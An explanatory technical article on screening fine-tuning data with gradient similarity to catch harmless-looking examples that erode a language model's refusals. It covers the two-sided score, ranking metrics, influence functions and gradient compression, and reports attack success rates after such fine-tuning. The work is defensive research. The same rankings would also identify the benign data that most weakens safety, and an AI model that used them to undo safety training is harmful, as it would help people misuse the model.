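# Making gradient-based safety screening of fine-tuning data affordable: projections, adapter gradients, checkpoint subsampling and proxy models

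## What gradient-based safety screening computes and why it is expensive

Gradient-based safety screening is an attempt to find and remove fine-tuning examples that would weaken a language model's safety training, before the model is trained on them. In fine-tuning, a developer continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples, usually pairs of an instruction and a good response, to suit it to a particular job. Most chat models have by then been trained to refuse requests for help with crime or violence, and fine-tuning can undo part of that training.

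Content filters catch openly harmful examples, but data that looks fine can also make a model less safe. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary questions and answers, made safety-trained models easier to misuse. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Follow the Gradient* that filters struggle with such data because a toxicity classifier or an AI judge rates what a text contains, while the damage comes from how training on the text changes the model. A gradient measures that change directly.

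A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model used in much of this research, has about seven billion of them. Each training example has a loss, a number that is low when the model gives high probability to the example's response. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training lowers the loss by moving each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient entry. A per-example gradient is the gradient for a single example. Apart from its sign and the step size, it is the change in the weights that training on that example would cause. Screening computes this gradient for every candidate example and compares it with the gradients of a reference set, a handful of examples already known to be harmful or safe.

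### Why harmless-looking data can weaken refusals

Nobody has a settled explanation. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, offer two conjectures. The simpler one is that an example about kitchen equipment may push the weights in the same direction as an example about burglary, although the texts share nothing. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for unrelated ones and 1 for identical ones. Against harmful examples, ordinary list-style answers had a similarity of 0.05, school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset 0.01, and random examples about −0.04. The signs fit the conjecture, but the gaps are only a few hundredths, so any approximation of a ranking based on them has little room for error.

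They also conjecture that safety training seems to act mostly on the first few tokens of a response (a token is a word or a piece of one), so data that trains a model to start with "1." may displace the apology that begins a refusal. To test the format itself, He and colleagues rewrote the responses of 100 random Alpaca examples as lists. Fine-tuning on the rewritten versions raised the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, from 13.0% to 55.5%.

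In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's weights throughout training, not just at the start and end. They built a "danger" direction by fine-tuning a model on unsafe examples and recording how far each weight moved, and a "safety" direction by training on people's preferences for safe answers. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. The weights drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction, while a safety rating from a separate scoring model fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0. Most of the drift came early, when the rating had fallen only to 4.0, and the steep drop came after the drift had accumulated. The drift appeared in all six combinations of three models and two datasets that they tried, but the late drop was less consistent. If this account is right, a single example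 seldom makes a model unsafe, and a screen should measure how much each example adds to the total drift.

*DataShield* (2026) finds that the benign examples that shift a model's internal activations furthest toward compliance degrade safety most. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models that take speech as input suppresses refusal but leaves them able to detect harmful requests. A plausible but unconfirmed explanation for why harmless data can make a model less safe is that training that rewards immediate, direct answers could suppress refusal without changing how the model represents harm.

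### From one training step to a score

The score that screening uses comes out of a short calculation. Let z be a candidate example, and let h be a harmful reference, meaning a harmful request paired with a response that complies. Write θ for the model's weights, L(h; θ) for the loss on h, and g(z) for the gradient of the loss on z. One step of plain gradient descent on z, with step size η, moves the weights to

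θ′ = θ − η g(z).

What matters for safety is how this step changes the loss on h. For a small move, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line close to a given point, gives

L(h; θ′) ≈ L(h; θ) + g(h) · (θ′ − θ).

The dot is an inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add everything up. Substituting the first line into the second and rearranging leaves

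L(h; θ) − L(h; θ′) ≈ η g(h) · g(z).

The left side is the drop in the loss on the harmful example, so a large positive value means that training on z made the model more likely to produce the complying response. The right side, apart from the step size, is the inner product of two gradients. The wording of z does not appear in the formula.

Before the formula was used in safety, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* as a way to trace a model's prediction back to the training examples behind it. Their method adds up the inner products over every step that used z. The part that the expansion drops shrinks with the square of the step size. On a small digit classifier with 240,000 weights, they found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual change in loss at each step, which is good evidence for single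 steps in a small network.

Fine-tuning a chat model differs from this setting in several ways. Developers train on batches, and each example in a batch of b contributes only 1/b of the step. He and colleagues found that the GSM8K examples most similar to harmful ones did much less harm in batches of 50 than in batches of 10 or 20, as expected of a score that compares examples one at a time. Developers also usually train with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's step according to past gradients, so the real update does not point exactly along g(z). *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data that improves a particular skill, replaces the candidate's raw gradient with the Adam update. He and colleagues kept the raw gradient and computed it only at the starting weights.

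The score has two weaknesses even with the right optimiser. It treats the effects of examples as additive, so two copies of one example count double. Xia and colleagues think this additivity is unlikely to hold. Also, a lower loss on a complying response is only an indirect measure of whether the model complies when someone asks.

### Normalisation, averaging and the two-sided score

In practice, the raw inner product ranks examples badly because it favours short responses. Xia and colleagues trace this to the loss, which is averaged over the tokens of the response. The gradient is therefore an average of token gradients, and its norm shrinks as the response gets longer, presumably because token gradients that point in different directions cancel one another. A three-word answer can so outscore a long one just because its gradient is larger. The remedy is to divide each gradient by its norm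 before taking the inner product, which gives the cosine similarity. He and colleagues adopted the same fix after raw gradients had picked short examples that made no intuitive sense.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of normalisation on their score, SQSD. It takes the update that one example would cause and subtracts its alignment with the safety direction from its alignment with the danger direction. They ranked Dolly by this score, drew five slices of 1,000 examples from the riskiest to the safest, and fine-tuned a separate Qwen3-8B on each. With normalisation, ASR fell at every step from the riskiest slice to the safest, from 71.3% to 2.6%. Without it, ASR was 13.1% for the riskiest slice and 41.3% for the middle one, so ASR no longer fell steadily as the slices got safer.

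Guan and colleagues keep the size of the gradient and treat an unusually large one as a warning sign in itself, after correcting for response length. When Wang and colleagues re-implemented this score for comparison, it did not order the slices correctly for any of the six pairs of model and dataset. They developed a rival method, but their result agrees with what the other groups report about raw size.

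Comparing every candidate with every reference takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results, so He and colleagues average the normalised gradients of the harmful references into a single vector, here H, and compare each candidate with that. They used ten references, all from the category of illegal activities, and suspect that a single category gives a cleaner average than a mixture would. The choice of references strongly affects the ranking. In one set of runs, the 100 top-scored examples led to an ASR of 54.8% with ten references and 17.1% with five. With ten references about hate speech instead of illegal activities, the ASR was 40.2%. A poor reference set gives a poor ranking even when the gradients are computed exactly.

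The last refinement adds a safe side. He and colleagues took the same harmful requests, paired them with refusals, and averaged those gradients into a second vector, S. With ĝ(z) for the normalised gradient of the candidate, the two-sided score is

score(z) = ĝ(z) · H − ĝ(z) · S.

A high score means that training on z pushes the model toward complying with the harmful requests and away from refusing them. Because inner products are linear, the score also equals ĝ(z) · (H − S), which suggests why the subtraction helps. The harmful and safe references share their requests, so the parts of the gradient that come from the topic, language or chat format appear in both H and S and cancel. The remainder is closer to the difference between complying and refusing, which is what the screen is meant to detect.

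### He and colleagues' test on Llama-2-7B-Chat

He and colleagues were the first to test this approach as a screen for benign data. They used keywords to remove openly harmful entries and safety-training examples from Alpaca, scored the rest with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and fine-tuned that model on the 100 highest-scoring examples, the 100 lowest-scoring, or 100 drawn at random. To keep the gradients informative, they computed the loss over only the first ten response tokens. They then gave each fine-tuned model 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted toward ASR. They repeated every run with five random seeds and did the same for Dolly.

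The unmodified model had an ASR of 0%. The table gives the average ASR (%) after fine-tuning for one-sided scores, which use only H, and for two-sided scores.

| Dataset | Random 100 | One-sided, top 100 | One-sided, bottom 100 | Two-sided, top 100 | Two-sided, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.0 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 66.5 | 3.8 |
| Dolly | 8.2 | 4.9 | 47.9 | 53.3 | 17.5 |

On Alpaca, the two-sided score separated harmful from safe examples well. Its top examples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 65.8%, and its bottom examples did less damage than a random draw. The one-sided score failed. On Alpaca, the examples whose gradients were least similar to those of the harmful references should have been the safest, but they produced an ASR of 53.1%, higher than the top-scored examples. On Dolly, the one-sided ranking was almost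 reversed. He and colleagues suspect confounding factors that similarity to harmful data alone does not capture. A filter that kept the data with low one-sided scores would have kept some of the most harmful examples.

The two-sided score also ranks examples imperfectly. On Dolly, its bottom-scored examples gave an ASR of 17.5%, more than double that of random ones, although results varied widely between seeds (a standard deviation of 12 points). On GSM8K, the ASR was 53.4% for the 100 top-scored examples, 41.0% for random ones and 19.4% for the bottom-scored ones, again with large spreads. The same selections from Alpaca also raised ASR in other models.

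Selecting 100 examples from each end of a ranking is also easier than ordering a whole dataset, and the score did much worse at the latter. When Wang and colleagues re-implemented it and cut the rankings into five slices, ASR fell steadily from the top slice to the bottom in only one of six settings. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the top slice gave 3.5% and the middle one 38.7%. Even on Llama-2-7B-Chat with Alpaca, He and colleagues' own pairing, the top slice gave 5.3% and the bottom slice 6.0%. Wang and colleagues do not mention applying the ten-token restriction, and if they left it out, that may explain part of the gap. Still, the two-sided gradient score has not been shown to order a whole dataset reliably, though it is promising, and an accurate approximation of it would share its errors.

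ASR figures can be compared within a study, but comparisons between studies are unreliable because the judges differ. He and colleagues measured an ASR of 95.8% for Alpaca-tuned models when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and 66.5% for the same models when GPT-3.5 was the judge. Wang and colleagues used LlamaGuard3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta.

Some studies evaluate the score directly and skip the fine-tuning. They usually report ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Reddy and colleagues used it to test whether gradients can identify insecure code that makes models broadly malicious, even on questions unrelated to programming, a case where text offers little help. They used the malicious answers of models fine-tuned on such code as references,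 then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by gradient similarity. ROC-AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model, so the gradients linked insecure code to unrelated malicious answers strongly in the first and weakly in the second.

A model's hidden states, its internal activations as it reads an example, take less computation than gradients because they need no backward pass. He and colleagues tried ranking examples by how similar their hidden states were to those of harmful examples. On Alpaca this did slightly better than gradients, with an ASR of 71.0% for the top examples. On Dolly it did worse, at 31.8%, and on GSM8K the ranking inverted, with 18.3% for the top examples and 47.3% for the bottom. They concluded that gradients, though they take more computation, are the more stable signal across datasets.

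### Four separate costs

Gradient scoring has four resource requirements, which grow for different reasons. A shortcut that eliminates one may not reduce another.

Screening an example requires a forward pass, which runs the example through the model to get the loss, and a backward pass, which works from the loss back through the layers to get the gradient. Reddy and colleagues estimate that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so computing a gradient is roughly equivalent to three forward passes. Ordinary training runs the same two passes, so scoring a dataset once takes at least as much compute as training on it for one epoch (one full pass over the data).

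Screening usually takes more compute because training software adds up the gradients of a batch internally and returns only the total, not the gradient of each example. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, explains that running the examples one at a time gets around this but is slow, because backward passes are fast only when the hardware can process many examples in parallel. His own method recovers the length of every example's gradient from a normal batched pass with almost no extra compute, but a screen also needs the gradient's direction.

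Going back to batches requires more memory. *Adaptive Optimization with Examplewise Gradients* (2021) shows how to make the software return a separate gradient for each example in a batch, but notes that storing them all may be infeasible when a model has many weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, one gradient stored at 2 bytes per entry occupies 14 GB, as much as the model itself. A batch of 32 would need 448 GB, while the A100 graphics processors that Xia and colleagues used have 80 GB each. The paper proposes handling one layer at a time, so that gradients for different layers are never in memory together. The same approach suits screening, since the inner product and the squared length of a gradient are both sums over layers.

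Storage is the most striking of the four, though it is avoidable when the references are fixed. At 14 GB per example, the gradients of Alpaca's 52,000 examples would take up about 728 TB. Storing them for four checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training, would take 2.9 petabytes. Tulu 3, the post-training dataset that Reddy and colleagues screened, has 939,343 examples and would need about 13 petabytes for a single checkpoint. With fixed references, a program can avoid this because the two-sided score is ĝ(z) · (H − S). It keeps the one vector H − S, computes each candidate's gradient, takes the inner product and discards the gradient. Storing gradients is useful when the references may change, for instance when a developer may later want to screen for a new kind of harm. Without stored gradients, every new reference set requires running all the passes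 again.

Comparing the gradients of 52,000 candidates with those of 20 references takes about a million inner products, each with 7 billion multiplications. He and colleagues' averaging reduces the number of comparisons per candidate from one per reference to a small constant, which leaves a modest amount of arithmetic for modern hardware. Reading the stored gradients back takes longer, about 40 hours for 728 TB at an assumed 5 GB per second.

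Xia and colleagues used shortcuts that greatly reduced storage, but computing the features still took most of the time. They scored about 270,000 examples with Llama-2-7B at four checkpoints, keeping only the gradients of a small trainable add-on to the model (an adapter) and compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers. The stored features took up 17.7 GB, compared with about 15 petabytes for full gradients. Computing the features took 48 hours on a single A100, and choosing the data from them took under a minute.

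The table sets the main shortcuts against the four costs.

| Shortcut | Forward and backward passes | Memory | Storage | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection or low-rank factors | Unchanged | Lower, if compression happens before the full gradient forms | Far lower | Far lower |
| Adapter gradients only | Nearly unchanged | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Top layers only | Full forward pass, shorter backward pass | Lower | Lower | Lower |
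| First few response tokens only | Shorter for long responses | Lower | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Fewer checkpoints | Proportionally fewer | Unchanged | Proportionally lower | Proportionally lower |
| Smaller proxy model | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |

The adapter row may look surprising, since an adapter has a tiny fraction of the model's weights, under 2% for Llama-2-7B in Xia and colleagues' setup. But the forward pass still runs in full, and the backward pass still has to go from the loss down to the lowest adapted layer, because the adapter's parts sit in layers throughout the network. The adapter saves the work of computing and storing gradients for the large frozen matrices.

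## What it means for a cheap ranking to agree with full scoring

Each of these shortcuts changes the scores, so a developer has to decide whether the approximate ranking is still good enough, which can be judged by its fidelity or its validity. Fidelity is how closely the approximate ranking matches full scoring, which uses uncompressed gradients over all the weights of the target model (the model the developer will fine-tune). Validity is how well a ranking predicts what training on the examples does to that model. Fidelity can be measured by comparing two sets of scores, without any training, but measuring validity requires repeated fine-tuning, sometimes hundreds of runs, so the most thorough tests use small models.

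### Spearman correlation and top-k overlap

Spearman correlation compares two orderings of the same n examples. Rank the examples by each method and let dᵢ be the difference between example i's two ranks. If no scores tie,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether a compressed network still ranks data as the original does. In a small test network, light compression left the loss fairly stable while the rank correlation fell much faster. One method in *GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) learns which gradient entries to keep by maximising the correlation between compressed and uncompressed inner products.

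Spearman correlation gives every part of the dataset equal weight, but a safety screen acts only on the highest-ranked examples. Suppose an approximate method orders 10,000 examples exactly as full scoring does, except that it swaps the top 100 with the next 100. Each of those 200 examples moves 100 places, and ρ is still about 0.99999. But a developer who reviews the top 100 in the approximate ranking sees none of the 100 examples that full scoring ranks highest.

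Top-k overlap detects this error. It is the share of full scoring's top k that also appears in the approximate ranking's top k. In the swap, it is 0% at k = 100 and 100% at k = 200, so an overlap figure means little without its k. The measure also treats small and large misses the same. At k = 100, an example that falls from rank 100 to 101 lowers the overlap as much as one that falls to 9,000. Two unrelated rankings of n examples have an expected overlap of k/n.

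### One correlation, different conclusions

If the approximate and full scores are jointly normal with a Pearson correlation of 0.8 (a Spearman correlation of 0.79), the expected overlap follows from the bivariate normal distribution. The table also gives the figures for a correlation of 0.95.

| Length of both lists | Overlap at 0.8 | Overlap at 0.95 | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 65% | 82% | 20% |
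| Top 1% | 38% | 67% | 1% |
| Top 0.2% (100 of 50,000) | 29% | 61% | 0.2% |

If the approximate and full scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, a developer who drops the top fifth by the approximate scores removes 65% of what full scoring would have removed. Most of the misses sit near the cut-off, where the full scores barely differ. The filter also removes about 98% of the examples that full scoring puts in its top 1%. But a search for the worst 100 of 50,000 examples, roughly the selection that He and colleagues made from Alpaca, would find only 29 of them. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore adequate for discarding a fifth of the data but poor for finding the worst hundred examples. Real scores may not be normal, and the extremes may agree better or worse than this model predicts, so a study of a shortcut should report overlap at the cut-off that a filter would use.

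### Measures that go beyond full scoring

ROC-AUC requires harmful and safe labels instead of full scores. It does not depend on how rare the harmful examples are, so it makes a screen for rare harm look better than it is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are harmful, the ROC-AUC is 0.92, and the harmful and harmless scores are normally distributed with equal spread. A cut-off that flags half of the harmful examples then also flags about 230 harmless ones.

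Labels also describe what an example contains, which may differ from how it affects the trained model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on an even mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and responses, separated the two with a ROC-AUC of 0.9998, while a gradient-based score reached 0.917. But filtering the data by the gradient score and retraining changed the model's misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard did.

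The linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares predictions with actual training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it by drawing many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and training a model without each one. They record each model's loss on a query, which for a safety screen could be a harmful reference h. For each omitted subset S, the scores alone also give a prediction:

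predicted rise in the loss on h ∝ Σ score(z), summed over every z in S.

The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes across all the subsets, usually averaged over many queries. Researchers also use it to measure how much accuracy compression loses, as *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) does for compressed gradients of different sizes.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under a few approximations, the LDS equals the ordinary correlation across training examples between their estimated and exact influence on the query. Like Spearman correlation, the LDS therefore describes the whole dataset and can hide errors among the most dangerous examples.

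They also found that more accurate influence values do not guarantee more accurate predictions. On a language model with 92 million weights, one of their methods had a relative error of 0.70 against the exact values and an LDS of 0.30, while another had a larger error, 0.82, but a better LDS, 0.39. Queries with large influence values dominate the error, while the LDS counts all queries equally. A small numerical error in compressed scores is thus weak evidence that the rankings are right.

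The LDS is also limited because it uses random subsets, which contain an ordinary mixture of data, whereas a safety filter removes examples that have something in common. If those examples reinforce one another, random removal may not reveal that effect.

The most direct measure is the result after fine-tuning: filter the data, train on the remainder and measure ASR. It is the outcome a developer cares about, but each run gives one noisy number for one cut-off, and two very different rankings can give the same number. Ilyas and Engstrom write the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ of a model's output f as

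E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

Better scores can reduce the first term. The second term is the variation between runs on the same data, due to factors such as example order. No ranking of the data can predict it. Since ASR can vary widely between seeds, a comparison of two filters needs several seeds and a control that removes the same amount of data at random.

### Testing the standard against retraining

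Full scoring is itself only a one-step estimate that leaves out the optimiser, the batch and later training. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, correct one omission. They estimate how a model would change if an example had been absent from its training, using

g(h) · C⁻¹ g(z),

where C is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes how the loss curves, and its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the loss rises steeply, since training resists movement along them. Leaving C out returns the inner product that safety screens use. For large models C is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which language models rarely do.

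In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores find the data that taught a model something. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained second models without any sentence containing a particular grammatical construction. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed set. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% did. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, while a plain keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Gradient similarity without curvature was consistently the weakest of the three methods they compared. Many of the other retrieved sentences were still related, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". They compressed the gradients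 and used one training seed, so compression and chance may explain some of the failures.

Paulo and colleagues tested influence rankings by their effect on model behaviour. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then ranked the examples by influence, split the ranking into ten slices and trained a model on each, with 12 seeds per experiment. The most influential slice gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above a random slice and the least influential about 20 points below, with an uneven rise in between. Cosine similarity between gradients did almost as well as EK-FAC. The scores came from compressed adapter gradients, so the test shows that even an approximate gradient ranking can have some validity. *Concept Influence* (2026) also ranks examples by influence, retrains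 and measures undesirable traits, using Qwen2.5-7B, and it too finds that examples within one category differ in how much harm they do.

Estimates made from a single copy of the weights do much worse in tests that remove data at random. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and averaged the LDS over 50 queries. EK-FAC with uncompressed gradients scored 0.257, and TrackStar, which compresses gradients and uses a simpler approximation to C, scored 0.184. SOURCE, which uses several checkpoints to approximate the course of training, scored 0.387. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, scored 0.983. It differentiates the query loss backward through every training step, including the optimiser's updates and the batches. Ilyas and Engstrom had found a similar gap on Gemma-2B. After adapter training on instruction data, MAGIC scored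 0.97 when they removed 1% of the data, while earlier methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than random guessing.

MAGIC is also linear, because it adds up the effects of single examples. Its near-perfect scores suggest that linearity causes little error when a developer removes a small random part of the data, and that the larger error comes from approximating a whole training run with information from one point. Linearity matters more for larger removals. On an image classifier, the LDS of exact influence fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when Chen, Golubovic and colleagues removed 5% of the data instead of 1%, although on their language model it stayed above 0.99. Neither the GPT-2 nor the Gemma-2B comparison includes plain gradient similarity, the form of full scoring that safety screens use, so its LDS in those settings remains unknown.

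Exact influence might be practical for a safety screen. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that each query takes three to five times as much computation as training, and a screen that averages its references into one vector has, in effect, one query. Quirke and colleagues recommend methods of this type where filtering safety-relevant data needs very high accuracy. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on biosecurity text and related data, then retrained it without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC scored highest. The loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens. But the method requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and its predictions apply to one run with a fixed order of examples. A developer must also train on the suspect data before scoring it.

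Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report the most pessimistic result in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 20 harmful examples mixed with ordinary Alpaca data, then tried to identify which training examples led to a given harmful answer. Accuracy is how often the highest-scoring example was harmful, and coverage is the harmful share of the top 20. The table compares raw gradient inner products with hidden-state similarity (all figures in %).

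| Harmful share of the data | Gradient accuracy | Gradient coverage | Hidden-state accuracy | Hidden-state coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.0 | 65.4 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| 25 | 29.2 | 32.8 | 97.5 | 49.7 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 13.4 | 97.7 | 51.3 |

With 8% of the data harmful, random picks would have 8% coverage, so gradients did little better than chance on coverage and worse than chance on accuracy. Two methods that include curvature did not fix this. Li, Zhao and colleagues' formula for the gradient score has no normalisation, which is a known cause of bad rankings and may explain part of the poor result. The task also suits hidden states, because openly harmful training examples resemble the harmful answer. On data that only looked harmless, He and colleagues found hidden states less reliable than gradients.

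Li, Zhao and colleagues also argue that the approach relies on weight changes, which do not necessarily track behaviour. Fine-tuning on benign data and on harmful data each moved the weights by a distance of 0.13, but ASR rose by 0.24 points with the benign data and 90.71 points with the harmful data. This does not refute gradient scoring, because an inner product depends on direction, which distance ignores. However, the model trained on the mixture matched the harmful model in ASR, even though its weights were as far from the harmful model's as from the benign model's (0.16 each). If gradients do predict safety, they must do so through a few directions among very many.

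### Copying a weak standard

Earlier work often checked one estimate against another. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights, reports that its approximations compete with much more expensive iterative methods. That is evidence of fidelity, and arithmetic limits what it implies about validity. If cheap scores have a correlation r with full scores, and full scores have a correlation v with the true effects, then the correlation between the cheap scores and the true effects lies within

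rv ± √((1 − r²)(1 − v²)).

With r = 0.8 and v = 0.3, about the Pearson correlation that Quirke and colleagues measured for EK-FAC, the shortcut's correlation with the true effects could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.81. If the shortcut's errors are unrelated to the true effects, it is 0.24. The shortcut may therefore predict damage better or worse than the full scoring it approximates, and only a retraining test of the shortcut itself can show which.

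Full scoring may still work as a coarse filter even if it predicts true effects weakly. If scores and true effects are jointly normal, the tenth of the data with the highest true effects averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The tenth chosen by a score with a correlation of 0.3 averages 0.53, and that excess adds up over hundreds of examples. This may be how Paulo and colleagues found large differences between slices, although similar estimates have a low LDS elsewhere. But the 100 examples that such a score ranks highest out of 10,000 would include only about 6 of the 100 most damaging, and a shortcut that reproduced the full ranking exactly would find the same 6.

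## Compressing gradients with random projection and low-rank storage

Random projection shrinks a gradient with billions of entries to a few thousand numbers and roughly preserves its similarity to other gradients. Unlike with the other shortcuts, a developer can estimate the projection's error before scoring any data. *Influence Sketching* (2016) used random projection to find influential examples in very large regressions. According to Li and colleagues, it has become the most popular way to scale up data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples.

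### Why inner products survive projection

Let g be a gradient with p entries. Let P be a matrix with k rows and p columns, which a program fills once with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1/k. The gradient feature is

g′ = P g,

a list of k numbers, where k is the projection dimension. Every candidate and every reference has to go through the same P.

For two gradients u and v, the inner product of their features is u · (PᵀP) v. Each diagonal entry of PᵀP is a sum of k squared random numbers, and each square averages 1/k, so the entry averages 1. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of products of independent, mean-zero numbers, so it averages 0. PᵀP is therefore the identity matrix on average, and the expected inner product of the features equals u · v.

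Any single draw of P misses that value by some amount. If the entries of P are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the error is

√((|u|²|v|² + (u · v)²) / k).

Screening normalises gradients to length 1, and their cosine similarities are close to 0, so keeping k numbers per gradient gives an error of about 1/√k, or 0.031 at k = 1,024 and 0.011 at k = 8,192. Halving the error takes four times as many numbers. The error does not depend on the model's size, so 8,192 numbers work as well for 70 billion weights as for one billion.

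The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to a whole dataset. In Hu and colleagues' version, a projection dimension on the order of ln(n)/ε² preserves the distances between all n gradients to within a factor of 1 ± ε, with high probability. Inner products follow from distances, since u · v = (|u + v|² − |u − v|²)/4. Going from Alpaca's 52,000 examples to Tulu 3's 939,343 raises ln(n) from 10.9 to 13.8, so the same guarantee needs a projection dimension only about a quarter larger.

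### Noise against the safety signal

How much of this error a safety ranking can tolerate depends on how far apart the scores are. He and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity with harmful gradients was 0.05 for list-style answers and about −0.04 for random examples, a gap of 0.09. The error on one score is about a third of that gap at k = 1,024 and an eighth at k = 8,192.

Comparing two examples combines the errors in both scores, so if their gradients are unrelated, the error in the difference is √2 times the error in one score. The table gives the chance that projection ranks the wrong example higher, assuming normally distributed errors. The last column uses the average for GSM8K maths problems, 0.01, which is closer to the average for lists.

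| Projection dimension | Error of one score | Random example outranks a list | Maths problem outranks a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.063 | 16% | 33% |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 2% | 18% |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | Almost never | 0.5% |

A 2% chance of error matters more when searching a large dataset for a few extreme examples. At k = 1,024, about one estimate in 480 is too high by more than 0.09. If all of Alpaca's 52,000 examples had the random average of −0.04, about 110 of them would reach the level of a typical list by chance, enough to fill a search for the worst 100, whereas none would at k = 8,192.

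These figures are only rough, because He and colleagues' similarities are averages over sets of examples. Their average for random examples had a standard deviation of 0.0032 across five samples. If each sample held 100 examples, as their fine-tuning sets did, and the figure averages the similarities of single examples, then single examples have a standard deviation of about 0.032. Projection to 1,024 numbers would add about as much noise, so the projected scores of ordinary examples would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the exact ones. At 8,192 numbers the correlation would be about 0.95. That is good enough to discard a fifth of a dataset, but by the earlier calculation the projected scores would still miss about 40% of the top 100 examples in 50,000.

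The actual damage is probably smaller, for two reasons. First, all examples go through the same P, so the error on a candidate's score is the inner product of its gradient with one fixed vector, (PᵀP − I)H. Examples whose gradients share a component also share the error from that component, which shifts their scores together without changing their order. Second, the noise in the two-sided score is proportional to the length of H − S, so anything that cancels between the harmful and safe references adds no noise.

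### Projecting without a giant matrix

A dense projection takes k × p multiplications per example. For a model with 7 billion weights and k = 8,192, that is 5.7 × 10¹³, about five times the arithmetic needed to compute the gradient of a 500-token example. The matrix would take 7 TB even at one bit per entry. Hu and colleagues ran out of GPU memory with dense Gaussian matrices on networks of only 4.8 and 13.3 million weights.

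TRAK, an attribution method from Park and colleagues (2023), gets around this with a fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, a structured random matrix that a program can apply without writing it out, in time roughly proportional to p log p. A sparse transform is simpler still. In its fastest version, the program adds each gradient entry, with a random sign, to one randomly chosen cell out of k. The work then depends on p and not on k, so a larger and more accurate feature takes no more arithmetic, and the program can skip zero entries. Hu and colleagues point out that the gradient of one example often has many zeros, because common activation functions switch off part of the network, and that summing gradients over a batch destroys this sparsity.

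All these methods still need each example's full gradient. LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, never forms it. Nearly all of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply an input activation by a weight matrix W. During the backward pass, the layer also receives an output gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's output. For the token at position t, write aₜ for the activation and bₜ for the output gradient. The gradient of W is a sum over tokens:

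G = Σₜ bₜ aₜᵀ.

LoGra uses two small random matrices, one for each side:

P_out G P_inᵀ = Σₜ (P_out bₜ)(P_in aₜ)ᵀ.

The right side can be computed from only the compressed activations and output gradients. If each activation vector and each output gradient is compressed to 32 numbers, every layer yields a 32 × 32 matrix, or 1,024 numbers. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the two random matrices have 262,144 entries in total, compared with 17 billion for a dense projection to the same size.

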